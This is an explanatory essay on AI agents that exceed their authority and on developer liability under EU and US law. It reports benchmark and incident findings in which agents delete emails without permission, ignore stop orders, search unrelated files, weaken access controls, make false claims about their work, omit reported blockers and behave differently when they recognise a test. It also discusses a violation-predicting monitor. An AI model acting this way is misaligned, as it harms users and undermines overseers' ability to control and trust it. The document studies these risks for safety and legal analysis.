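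A test that looks only for harm would also miss many cases. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion, and the agent deletes some promotional emails without asking. The user loses nothing of value but never agreed to let the agent decide. More than a third of the runs in which an agent overstepped came from tasks where the forbidden action caused no direct harm to safety or privacy.

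Cao and colleagues found that models that completed more tasks also overstepped more, whereas Zhang, Li and colleagues found no correlation between task completion and overstepping. The difference probably comes from which models each benchmark tested. Three of the four models in AuthorizationBench completed about 95% of their tasks, and none was as weak as Llama-4-Maverick. Both benchmarks suggest that, among strong models, task success is a poor guide to whether the agent stayed within bounds. Overall, the overstepping rate was about the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%).

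Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest, but this doesn't show that asking caused the difference. In 68% of the overstepping runs where the agent asked something, it asked only after its first unauthorised action. The user was also a program that always replied and refused every forbidden proposal. The testers in Anthropic's experiment would have been less help, since they approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

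### Agents that try to get around an error

Both benchmarks tempt the agent to exceed its authority, but an ordinary error may also lead it to do so. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple requests, such as summarising a file, and simulated faults such as a missing file, a refused permission or a nonexistent web page, with no attacker involved. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with a fault (64.9%), the agent did something the researchers rated medium or high risk, such as searching unrelated files, weakening an access control or making a false claim about its work. In half of these cases, it didn't tell the user about the unsafe behaviour.

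The agents mostly ran on GPT-5, with smaller tests of other OpenAI models, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.8. Several had full access to files and the command line, and the paper argues that many people run them this way. In some tasks, the requested file didn't exist, so the right response was to stop and say so. The 64.9% therefore measures what agents do when they are stuck and have broad access. This situation is a small part of normal use, but every long-running agent eventually reaches it.

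In one trial run, an agent using GPT-5.2 was asked only to open a text file on a researcher's website. When it couldn't find the file, it searched for the researcher's other public projects and read every text file in them. One contained a well-known set of safety test questions, including requests for help with a bioweapon. The account was blocked, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security.

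PocketOS's mismatched credential, the solicitor's locked file and, in *Agents of Chaos*, Ash's lack of a tool for deleting an email each blocked an agent that had enough access to try something else. A designer who tests only tasks that go smoothly will not learn whether the agent stays within its task when it is blocked.

### An inbox that was too large

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Yue writes that this had worked well on a "toy inbox", but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. Models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software shortens earlier parts of a long conversation to make room. According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction to wait during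 compaction. It started deleting emails and continued after she told it from her phone to stop, so she ran to the computer to stop it.

Yue had relied on the instruction still being in the text the model received when it chose its next action. That was true of the small inbox, and there was no obvious reason to write it down. The user, the agent and the request stayed the same, but the new inbox was much larger, which broke the assumption. Moving the workflow was the drift, and the agent then overstepped its authority with the deletion.

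Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said weeks of success with the workflow had made her overconfident, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Those weeks were reasonable evidence that the agent followed the instruction while it was in context. But if the small inbox never triggered compaction, no amount of success there would be evidence of how the agent would behave after compaction.

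The cause isn't completely settled. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue saying she had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find and might have missed one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also relies on her report. But both explanations concern text that a model had to receive and follow. A credential that could read emails but not delete them would have enforced the limit whatever happened to the conversation, and the agent could still have produced its list of suggestions. A trial on a copy of the full inbox might have revealed the problem without risking any emails.

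### When a violation becomes likely

An agent may also cause a violation through a series of steps that each look acceptable. For example, it might read customer records for a report, save some of them in a working file, and then email the file outside the company. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) call this "safety drift" in *SAFETYDRIFT* and try to predict the violation before it happens. Their use of the term differs from "safety drift" in the sense of people gradually weakening precautions.

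The method treats a run as an absorbing Markov chain. A Markov chain moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An absorbing state is one the chain never leaves. Here that state is "violated", because nobody can take back a leaked document.

An invented example shows how the calculation works. Suppose an agent's run is either "safe" or "elevated", where elevated means the agent has opened something sensitive. The table gives the probability of each state after the next step.

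| Current state | Safe | Elevated | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Elevated | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let *s* be the expected number of steps to a violation from the safe state, and *e* the number from the elevated state. Each is one step plus the expected number remaining after that step:

*s* = 1 + 0.90*s* + 0.08*e*

*e* = 1 + 0.10*s* + 0.80*e*

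Solving these gives *s* ≈ 23.3 and *e* ≈ 16.7. The same table gives the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps.

| Steps | Starting from safe | Starting from elevated |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 36% |
| 10 | 31% | 53% |
| 50 | 90% | 93% |

The probability of a violation approaches 100% as the number of steps grows. Each step carries at least a 2% chance of violation, so the chance of avoiding one for *n* steps is at most 0.98 to the power *n*, which approaches zero. The same would happen if the chance per step were one in a million. In any chain with finitely many states, a violation will eventually occur with certainty if one can be reached from every state, in one or more steps, and the run can't end in any other way.

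Dhodapkar and Pishori report the same certainty for their own model and attribute it to risk levels that never fall. But the invented agent can return from elevated to safe, and it still violates eventually. Violation is certain in both chains because neither has a state for finishing the task. If the invented agent had a 10% chance of finishing before each step, its probability of ever committing a violation, starting from safe, would fall from 100% to about 25%, although its behaviour while working would be unchanged. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that real agents finish and stop, and that the probability of a violation within the expected length of a task is more useful.

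The chance of a violation varied greatly between tasks. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks, producing 357 runs. They assigned each step one of five risk levels, based on the most sensitive data the agent had opened, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions could be undone. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance stayed below 5% at every level.

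The paper's monitor looks up this probability at each step and raises an alarm if it is too high. In a test on 72 runs, it caught 94.7% of the violations, an average of 3.7 steps early, with false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs. These results look less impressive when the violations are counted by task type. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the other 157 did. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task at the start, without watching the agent, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations and raised false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%).

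Most of the information therefore seems to come from the type of task. Even that finding depends on how the researchers labelled the runs. Their software could detect that an agent had sent an email after opening sensitive data, but not whether the email contained any of that data. An agent that removed the customers' details could still have counted as a violator, which may help explain why every communication run failed. A deployer could still use the approach with records of its own agent if it checked what the messages contained and included a state for finishing the task.

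### Whether newer models stay within bounds

Neither authorization benchmark tested the newest models. The first tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen models, and the second tested the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, but OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2. The lower rates in AuthorizationBench don't show that models have improved, because the two benchmarks use different tasks.

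OpenAI's tests compare successive models on the same tasks. One test stems from a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newton (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, calls this an autonomous attack. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards. The test checks whether a model stays within its limits when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, exceeded its limits in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

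That is a large improvement in the kind of situation where agents tend to overstep. In a separate test of workplace mistakes, such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's error rate was 89% lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's and 74.7% lower than that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The results count against the idea that more capable models must overstep more.

A score of zero in one test doesn't show that the problem has gone, because a model's score depends heavily on the situation. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 48% in OpenAI's test and 15.4% in AuthorizationBench. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra did go outside its assigned scope in simulated security tests. The institute cautions that the model often considered whether the environment was simulated, so it might behave differently in a real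 one.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they were more likely to fail to report a problem that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex made these omissions much less common. Such an omission isn't itself overstepping, but it makes overstepping harder to detect, because a user who doesn't know that a file was missing has no reason to ask where the agent's answer came from.

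*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will overstate how safe it is in use. Running AuthorizationBench on the new models would give an independent comparison, but it wouldn't remove this problem.

The evidence so far suggests that better training can reduce overstepping considerably, at least in situations the developer has anticipated. But a better model can still overstep more often if the deployer gives it much more work. An agent that oversteps in 1% of its tasks and does 20 tasks a month will overstep about once every five months. If its successor oversteps in only 0.2% of tasks but does 200 a month, it will overstep about once every two and a half months. Each overstep can also do more damage if the deployer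 has given the successor wider access because it seems more trustworthy.

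## What the law counts as foreseeable misuse

When an agent sends out a confidential file or deletes a database, the person harmed may want the developer to pay. The developer's liability depends partly on how it could have expected people to use the agent. It also depends on who suffered the loss and what kind of loss it was, and these limits rule out many claims even when the harm was easy to foresee.

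### A term from machine safety

Manufacturers of machines have long had to plan for people who don't follow the manual. IDEC, which makes industrial controls, gives the usual machine-safety definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the designer did not intend but "which can result from readily predictable human behavior". Suppose a packing machine jams several times an hour. According to the manual, the operator is supposed to switch it off before clearing a jam, but restarting takes five minutes, so the operator reaches in while the machine is running. The designer didn't intend this, but anyone who watched the operator for a day would expect it.

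European machinery law requires manufacturers to include reasonably foreseeable misuse in their risk analysis. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, from KAN, a German body concerned with workplace safety standards, describes it as the "expected use" of the machine, as opposed to the use the manufacturer indicates.

The EU's AI Act applies the same idea to AI. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the instructions, technical documentation, sales materials and public statements. The provider, usually the developer, is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that departs from the intended purpose but can result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from the system's interaction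 with other systems, such as another company's AI.

Sales materials help determine a system's intended purpose, so a developer can turn a misuse into an intended use by advertising it. If an assistant's manual describes one user but its advertisements show a sales team sharing it, sharing is arguably part of its purpose. The reference to other systems also matters for agents, because another company's agent might use an assistant in a way the assistant's developer never intended.

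The table separates foreseeable misuse from three things that people confuse with it, using an email assistant designed for one person.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use | The owner asks the assistant to draft replies. |
| Foreseeable misuse | The owner goes on leave and lets two colleagues give it instructions. |
| Unforeseeable misuse | The owner has it control the oxygen supply of a fish farm by email. |
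| Foreseeable crime by a third party | A stranger hides an instruction in an email to steal the owner's files. |

The stranger's attack is as easy to foresee as the colleagues' requests, but the stranger is an outsider who intends the harm. So the legal question about the attack is instead whether the assistant should have been better protected.

What counts as foreseeable also changes as evidence accumulates. The first developer of a personal assistant might have been surprised that owners opened it to the internet, but a developer of a similar product could hardly claim surprise after several organisations had counted tens of thousands of exposed OpenClaw gateways.

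### A duty that covers only high-risk systems

The AI Act's main duty concerning foreseeable misuse is in the European Commission's *Article 9*, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The provider must evaluate the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, along with any others that appear in data collected after release. It must reduce these risks through the system's design as far as is technically feasible, so it cannot rely on a warning in the manual when a design change is feasible. It must also add controls for the remaining risks where appropriate and give deployers the information they need.

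Article 9 is somewhat unclear about what a provider must do about misuse after evaluating it. The step that requires protective measures refers only to risks identified in the first step, which concerns intended use. But a later paragraph requires the provider to reduce the risks "identified and evaluated" throughout the process, which seems to include misuse. The article also excludes risks that the provider can't reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

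*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels research centre CERRE, describes two ways a system can be high-risk. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I. Or its purpose may be listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. An agent that ranks job applicants has a listed purpose, but one that sorts email or edits code normally doesn't, however much access it has, so its developer has no duty under Article 9 to study how people misuse it.

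People can use general assistants for almost anything. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) writes that the user of such a tool defines its purpose, so a user who chooses a high-risk use may take on the provider's duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) places more responsibility on the provider. Under the draft, if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes them, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

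The draft nevertheless keeps foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose. The odd result is that the AI Act requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse only if their system is already high-risk because of its intended purpose. Suppose a developer sells an office assistant and tells customers in the manual, the contract and every advertisement not to rank job applicants with it. Some customers will do so anyway. Because ranking applicants is a misuse, it doesn't make the assistant high-risk, and the developer has no duty under Article 9 to evaluate that use. A developer that sells the same assistant for any office task probably has that duty.

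The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, an article from a compliance company, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

The AI Act deals with repurposing mainly in *Article 25*. If a deployer changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the deployer takes on the provider's duties. The same applies to anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system or, generally, puts their own name on one.

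The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but has to help the new one. Since the amendments of July 2026, this help expressly includes technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. The original provider doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. A deployer who ignores such an instruction therefore has to assess the system even though its developer doesn't have to tell it anything more.

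Article 25 works best when somebody makes a clear decision. In one of CERRE's examples, a company uses a general-purpose assistant to build a tool for filtering job applicants. The company has changed the assistant's purpose, so it becomes the provider. In another, a company gives all its employees a general assistant. Human resources staff use it to summarise CVs, and some begin to compare candidates systematically. They still rank the candidates themselves, so it is unclear whether or when the purpose has changed. Counting such small changes could make many companies providers of high-risk systems because of what a few employees do, but if they are not counted, the assistant may come to influence hiring without anybody taking on a provider's duties.

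Agents add a further difficulty. CERRE points out that an agent connected to a company's systems may contribute to a high-risk purpose even though nobody deployed it for that. Article 25 depends on someone modifying the intended purpose, so CERRE considers it badly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour. (Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or advised on CERRE's series, though CERRE states that they are not responsible for its content.)

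The Act's test for a substantial modification can also miss gradual change. Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan for it in that assessment and the change affects the system's compliance or alters its assessed purpose. A provider that plans for more changes at the start will therefore make fewer changes that need a new assessment later.

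CERRE gives the example of a hospital that links four AI systems from different suppliers. One estimates how risky an operation will be, and two others use its score to advise on anaesthesia and to watch for complications afterwards. The first supplier makes a planned update that improves its system's accuracy for elderly patients. But the same score now means something slightly different, and the other two systems may perform worse because nobody tested them with the new scores. The danger to patients may have increased even though none of the systems has undergone a substantial modification.

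According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), the draft guidelines treat linked systems as a single system for classification if each one's output influences decisions. This rule helps determine whether the combination is high-risk, but not which supplier should have noticed that the scores had changed.

None of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties applies yet. The amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, instead of August 2026, and 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, a year later than planned. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* reports that the amendments added no new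 high-risk uses and removed AI in machinery from the high-risk rules.

### When software is defective

The AI Act sets rules for providers on preventing harm, but people seeking compensation must rely on other laws. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while its 1985 predecessor still covers older ones. Under the new directive, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

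The new directive expressly covers software, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. It excludes information itself, including the contents of an e-book and source code on its own.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The directive's examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the behaviour of children. Its preamble also refers to use that results from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". That wording is narrower than the AI Act's definition, which doesn't mention lawfulness. An employee's predictable use of an assistant to defraud customers might fit the AI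 Act's wording but not the directive's.

Manufacturers can't avoid liability by listing every danger in the manual, because a warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour, such as an AI agent, also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

If a criminal exploits a defect, the manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same. But the victim has to show that the weakness was a defect, which could be difficult with prompt injection. A developer might argue that the public can't expect protection from an attack that no one knows how to prevent completely. The victim might reply that people can at least expect limits on what an agent does after a successful attack. The directive excuses defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time,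 but this defence would be of little use because developers have known about prompt injection for years.

A victim without access to an agent's logs may struggle to prove what it did. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

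### Control after the sale

A manufacturer of ordinary goods can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. Software developers often won't be able to do this under the European Union's directive, because a manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates. It remains liable if a later defect comes from its own update, from a substantial modification it authorised, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. It is not responsible for a safety update that the owner didn't install.

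Suppose a developer's update turns off the prompt that asked users to approve outgoing emails. If this makes the agent defective, the developer can't defend itself by showing that the agent was safe when the customer bought it. If the customer turned off the prompt instead, a court would have to consider whether the developer should have expected this and designed for it.

A component is also within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer has authorised others to connect it. Making a connection technically possible, or not prohibiting it, doesn't count as consent. An extension that a user finds on an unrelated website would therefore probably be outside an agent developer's control. An extension that the developer offers in its own marketplace is more likely to be within its control, especially if the developer presents it as part of the product.

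Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others or puts it into service becomes its manufacturer. Courts first look to product safety laws to decide which changes are substantial. If those laws set no threshold, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. The new manufacturer is not liable for damage from a part that the modification didn't affect.

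Under this default test, a change that the original manufacturer foresaw is not a substantial modification. If a developer's risk assessment says that offices will share a personal AI assistant, the developer can't later argue that sharing turned it into somebody else's product. Leaving sharing out of the assessment would not help much, because a court judging whether the assistant was defective would still consider its foreseeable use. Adding users also may not modify the product at all, since the software stays the same.

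Updates may bring older agents under the new rules. According to the preamble, if an update substantially modifies a product, the product counts as newly supplied at that moment. If a developer sold an agent in 2025 and replaces its model in 2027, the directive may cover the updated agent, but only if the new model is a substantial modification.

### Losses that the directive covers

| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
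|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| Psychological harm | Yes, if medically recognised |
| Damage to a person's property | Yes, except the defective product itself and property used only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless the data are used for work |
| A leak of private information | Not by itself |
| Lost income without any of the damage above | Not by itself |
| A company's own losses | No |

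A person whose data an agent deletes must also have suffered a loss to claim compensation. Someone who can restore the files from a backup at no cost has usually lost nothing that the directive would compensate.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and people sue under that law rather than the directive. National rules generally can't be stricter or looser than the directive, but under certain conditions a state can hold manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered. National law also determines how courts calculate compensation and whether it includes pain and suffering, so the same accident may bring different awards in different countries.

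### United States

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law. Many courts draw on the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. It is binding only if a court adopts it, and some states use other tests.

Under the Restatement, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Someone harmed by an agent that runs commands without approval would therefore need to propose a better design, such as one that runs the agent in a restricted environment by default. Inadequate instructions or warnings can also make a product defective. But a warning that leaves much of the danger in place is not enough if the manufacturer could reasonably have designed the danger out.

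If misuse or modification of a product was foreseeable, it may show that the design should have accounted for it. If it was so unusual and costly to prevent that no reasonable manufacturer would have prevented it, there may be no defect. Misuse or modification can also break the causal link between a defect and the harm. Even when a claim succeeds, many states reduce the compensation according to the user's share of the fault.

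Another obstacle is the economic loss rule. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the Supreme Court held that companies chartering oil tankers could not recover under maritime product liability law for turbines that had damaged only themselves, and that contract law was the proper remedy. State courts widely apply a similar rule, and the Restatement generally allows recovery of financial losses only if they follow from harm to a person or to property other than the product. If a company loses sales because its agent stops working, it normally has to rely on its contract.

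Courts have also not settled whether AI software is a product. The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property but includes other things distributed and used in a similar way. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product but suggested that software might be.

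In May 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's death after conversations with a chatbot. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The ruling was preliminary and doesn't bind other courts. The distinction could help someone harmed by an agent's action, such as deleting a file, because the claim would be about what the software did and not an idea it expressed.

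### A shared assistant sends out a medical file

Suppose eight people at a travel agency share an assistant that its developer sells for use by one person. A customer has sent the agency a medical file to arrange oxygen on a flight. An employee asks the assistant to send another traveller "the documents for Friday", and it attaches the customer's medical file. The developer's manual specifies a separate assistant for each person.

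The developer could easily have foreseen that an office would share the assistant, so the customer can argue that the assistant was defective, despite the warning and even though someone else had bought it. But the Product Liability Directive doesn't compensate a privacy infringement by itself. The developer owes nothing under the directive for the customer's embarrassment and anger, although the directive does cover medically diagnosed depression caused by the disclosure.

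The agency is the more obvious one to claim against because it decided how to handle the customer's file. The directive does not affect the right to compensation under EU data protection law, so the customer may be able to claim from the agency under that law. The developer may also owe compensation under that law, depending on its role in processing the file. The AI Act would probably not help the customer, because arranging travel is not a high-risk use.

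In the United States, a leaked file usually doesn't count as injury or property damage, so the customer would have to rely on privacy or negligence law. It is unsettled there whether people are entitled to expect an assistant sold to one person to keep several people's work separate.

### An old credential deletes a database

A second company prints photo albums. Its coding agent runs into an error, finds a credential that an employee created two years earlier, and uses it to delete the database. The company loses a week of orders, and several customers lose their only copies of family pictures.

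Old credentials are common enough for the agent's developer to have expected them. The company still has no claim under the directive, which compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for work. It could sue the developer or the hosting provider for breach of contract, but the terms of service may limit what either has to pay. The directive prohibits such limits only for claims made under it.

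The customers are natural persons, but it is unclear whether their pictures qualify. The customers took them for private reasons, while the company held them for its business. The directive doesn't specify whose use determines whether data are professional, and its preamble excludes data with mixed uses. If the pictures qualify, the customers can claim the cost of recovering them. They may get little for pictures that can't be recovered, because sentimental value is not a material loss and compensation for it depends on national law.

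If the agent was defective, the developer can't reduce what it owes the customers by blaming the company for keeping the credential. The developer may be able to recover part of the money from the company afterwards.

An American court would not reject the company's claim just because it is a company. Under the economic loss rule, the company could recover for the lost orders only if the deleted data were property other than the product, and courts disagree on whether data are property for this purpose. The company's failure to withdraw the credential could also reduce its compensation.

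### A hobby project ends up on the internet

In the third case, a student publishes a free, open-source assistant that trusts every connection from the owner's own machine. Users put it behind a proxy so they can reach it from their phones, which makes strangers' connections appear to come from that machine too. An intruder finds one of these assistants and deletes the owner's private files.

The same thing could have happened with OpenClaw, so the student could have foreseen it. The lost files are also the kind of private data that the directive protects. But the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so the owner has no claim against the student under it. The AI Act also exempts most open-source systems unless they are supplied for a high-risk use or fall under its bans or transparency rules, according to the amended text in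 Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The owner can sue the intruder, if anyone finds them, or try to show that the student was negligent under national law, which the directive leaves in place. If a company had sold the owner a ready-made version of the assistant, that company could be liable as a manufacturer for a defect in the student's code. The owner's decision to expose the assistant might reduce the compensation, though this would be less likely if the company had supplied it already exposed.

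A project can also become commercial. The directive applies if the student supplies the software for a price, or in exchange for personal data used for more than improving its security, compatibility or interoperability. Occasional donations would probably not make the project commercial, but a monthly fee for a hosted version would bring at least that version under the directive. The free version's status is less certain if it mainly attracts customers to the paid one.

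The Restatement's rules are similarly limited to those in the business of selling or distributing products. An American owner could still claim negligence, but would have to persuade a court that a student who gives away code owes a duty of care to strangers who use it. Open-source licences also usually disclaim liability, and courts may differ on how much protection that gives.

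## How much responsibility falls on developers

Developers often aren't legally liable for harm they could have foreseen. For example, a student who gives away an AI assistant owes nothing under the EU's product liability rules when an intruder deletes an owner's files. But the student still has to decide what to do after learning that people are exposing the assistant to the internet.

One option is to state the assumption in the documentation and leave the rest to deployers. The argument that developers owe more than this has four premises:

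1. The kinds of drift are predictable, even if particular incidents are not.
2. Developers can often observe drift.
3. Developers can often reduce drift more cheaply than deployers can.
4. Someone who foresees a harm and can cheaply reduce it should do so, even if another person's choice comes in between.

If these premises hold, the developer should enforce, monitor or revise an assumption as well as state it. The developer of an assistant built for one user could enforce that assumption by making the software refuse instructions from anyone else. The developer could monitor it by having the software detect a second person and alert the owner, or revise it by accepting that offices share assistants and giving each person separate permissions. As with OpenClaw, rewriting the manual alone would not change existing deployments.

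### Two products with the same warning

Suppose two companies sell nearly identical assistants, and both manuals warn owners not to connect the assistant to the internet without a password. If an owner does so, one product starts anyway. The other displays the warning and won't start unless the owner changes a setting. Each product has 10,000 owners, of whom 1,000 try to run it without a password, 800 by mistake and 200 on purpose.

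If the product only warns, strangers can reach all 1,000 assistants. If it refuses, the 800 learn of their mistake and can set a password, while the 200 can override the refusal. Both companies gave their customers the same information, but the one whose product refuses did better because the refusal puts the warning in front of owners when they can act on it. It also gives the company better grounds for saying that the 200 accepted the risk.

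This example assumes that owners read the message. If a popular guide tells them to paste in the override, many of the 800 will do so without thinking, and the refusal will achieve little. Thousands of database servers stayed open even after their developers changed the defaults.

### Predictable before or only afterwards

The same kinds of drift keep recurring, which supports the first premise. People exposed databases to the internet years before they exposed assistants, and administrators left old permissions in place long before agents could use them.

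Critics can reply that almost anything looks foreseeable once it has happened. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and three-quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify it. Other participants saw equivalent evidence but also learned that a flood had occurred, and most judged the city negligent for not taking the precaution.

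One way to avoid hindsight bias is to consider only what a developer could have known at release, and ask whether it supported a prediction specific enough to suggest a precaution. "Some owners will put this on the internet without a password" is specific enough, but "Somebody will use this badly" is too vague to suggest one.

This test doesn't remove hindsight entirely. A developer might list fifty plausible kinds of drift before release and have the resources for precautions against only ten. If one of the remaining forty causes an accident, critics will point to the list and overlook the other thirty-nine that the developer also had to leave unaddressed. The first premise is therefore strongest for drift that has already affected several products, and weaker for new features. The inbox deletions by Summer Yue's agent are a borderline case. Developers of such software know that it shortens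 long conversations, but they may not have expected a user to rely on a single chat message to prevent deletions.

### What a developer can see

A company that hosts an agent handles every request, so it can see a lot of drift directly. The maintainers of an open-source agent may collect no usage data, and collecting it would reduce their users' privacy. In the 2023 OpenAI paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues warned that keeping records of agents' sessions creates privacy risks and may lead users to censor themselves. They also worried that governments could use monitoring for central control. In June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum still listed privacy-preserving monitoring as an open research problem.

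Developers can avoid part of this problem because many kinds of drift are visible in an agent's settings. Software on the owner's machine can check whether approvals are on, whether the agent accepts outside connections, how many people instruct it, and when it last used each permission. It can then warn the owner without sending anything to the developer.

But the developer can't learn from a local warning how common a problem is, or tell from settings whether anyone reads the approval prompts. Owners who volunteer their data may also be more careful than those who don't. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 owners agree to share their settings, and 5% of them have exposed their assistants. If 20% of the other 8,000 have too, the true share is 17%, more than three times what the developer sees.

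Suppose a developer's data show that a quarter of users bypass a safeguard. (Anthropic's figure for Claude Code sessions that began with approval prompts switched off was about the same.) A threat model that relies on the safeguard is wrong for those users. The data don't show whether they are reckless or the safeguard is a nuisance that protects nobody, so the developer should at least find out why they bypass it. If they mostly work on isolated machines with nothing valuable on them, changing nothing may be reasonable. If they work on live systems, the developer could replace the safeguard with one that people will tolerate, or restrict what the agent can reach while the safeguard is off.

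If developers had this duty only when they knew about drift, they could avoid it by never measuring anything. In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), Anthropic hopes that more developers will publish evidence of how people use agents and where the agents struggle. Developers would have a reason not to publish if doing so created duties that competitors could escape by not investigating. The duty therefore has to include looking for drift when that takes little effort, and paying attention to what others have published.

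A volunteer who maintains a free assistant at weekends can reasonably decide against adding data collection, which would take scarce time and might drive away users who chose the assistant for its privacy. But the volunteer still receives bug reports, and may learn without collecting any data that several thousand copies are exposed, because a security firm publishes a count. If making the assistant refuse outside connections by default would then take an evening, the volunteer should do it.

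A volunteer who writes an assistant doesn't owe its users a security team, although an intrusion harms them as much as if a company had written the software. A business that sells a hosted version earns money from the assistant and can see how its customers run it, so it is better placed to do the security work that the volunteer doesn't.

### Who can reduce the risk most cheaply

A developer can often fix a problem once so that thousands of deployers don't each have to. If 20,000 deployers each spend half an hour a year checking their network settings, and their time is worth $40 an hour, the checks cost $400,000 a year, and some deployers will still get them wrong. Building the check into the software might cost the developer $40,000.

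The advantage of having the developer take a precaution disappears when the precaution depends on local knowledge. Shavit and colleagues note that the company that adapts a model for a particular use may know the field better than the model's developer, or even the user. The developer of an email assistant can't know which folder contains a law firm's staff appraisals. But it can let the firm grant access to one folder instead of the whole store, which the firm can't do unless the product offers that option. Deployers can set any extra option wrongly, so the developer still has to choose sensible defaults.

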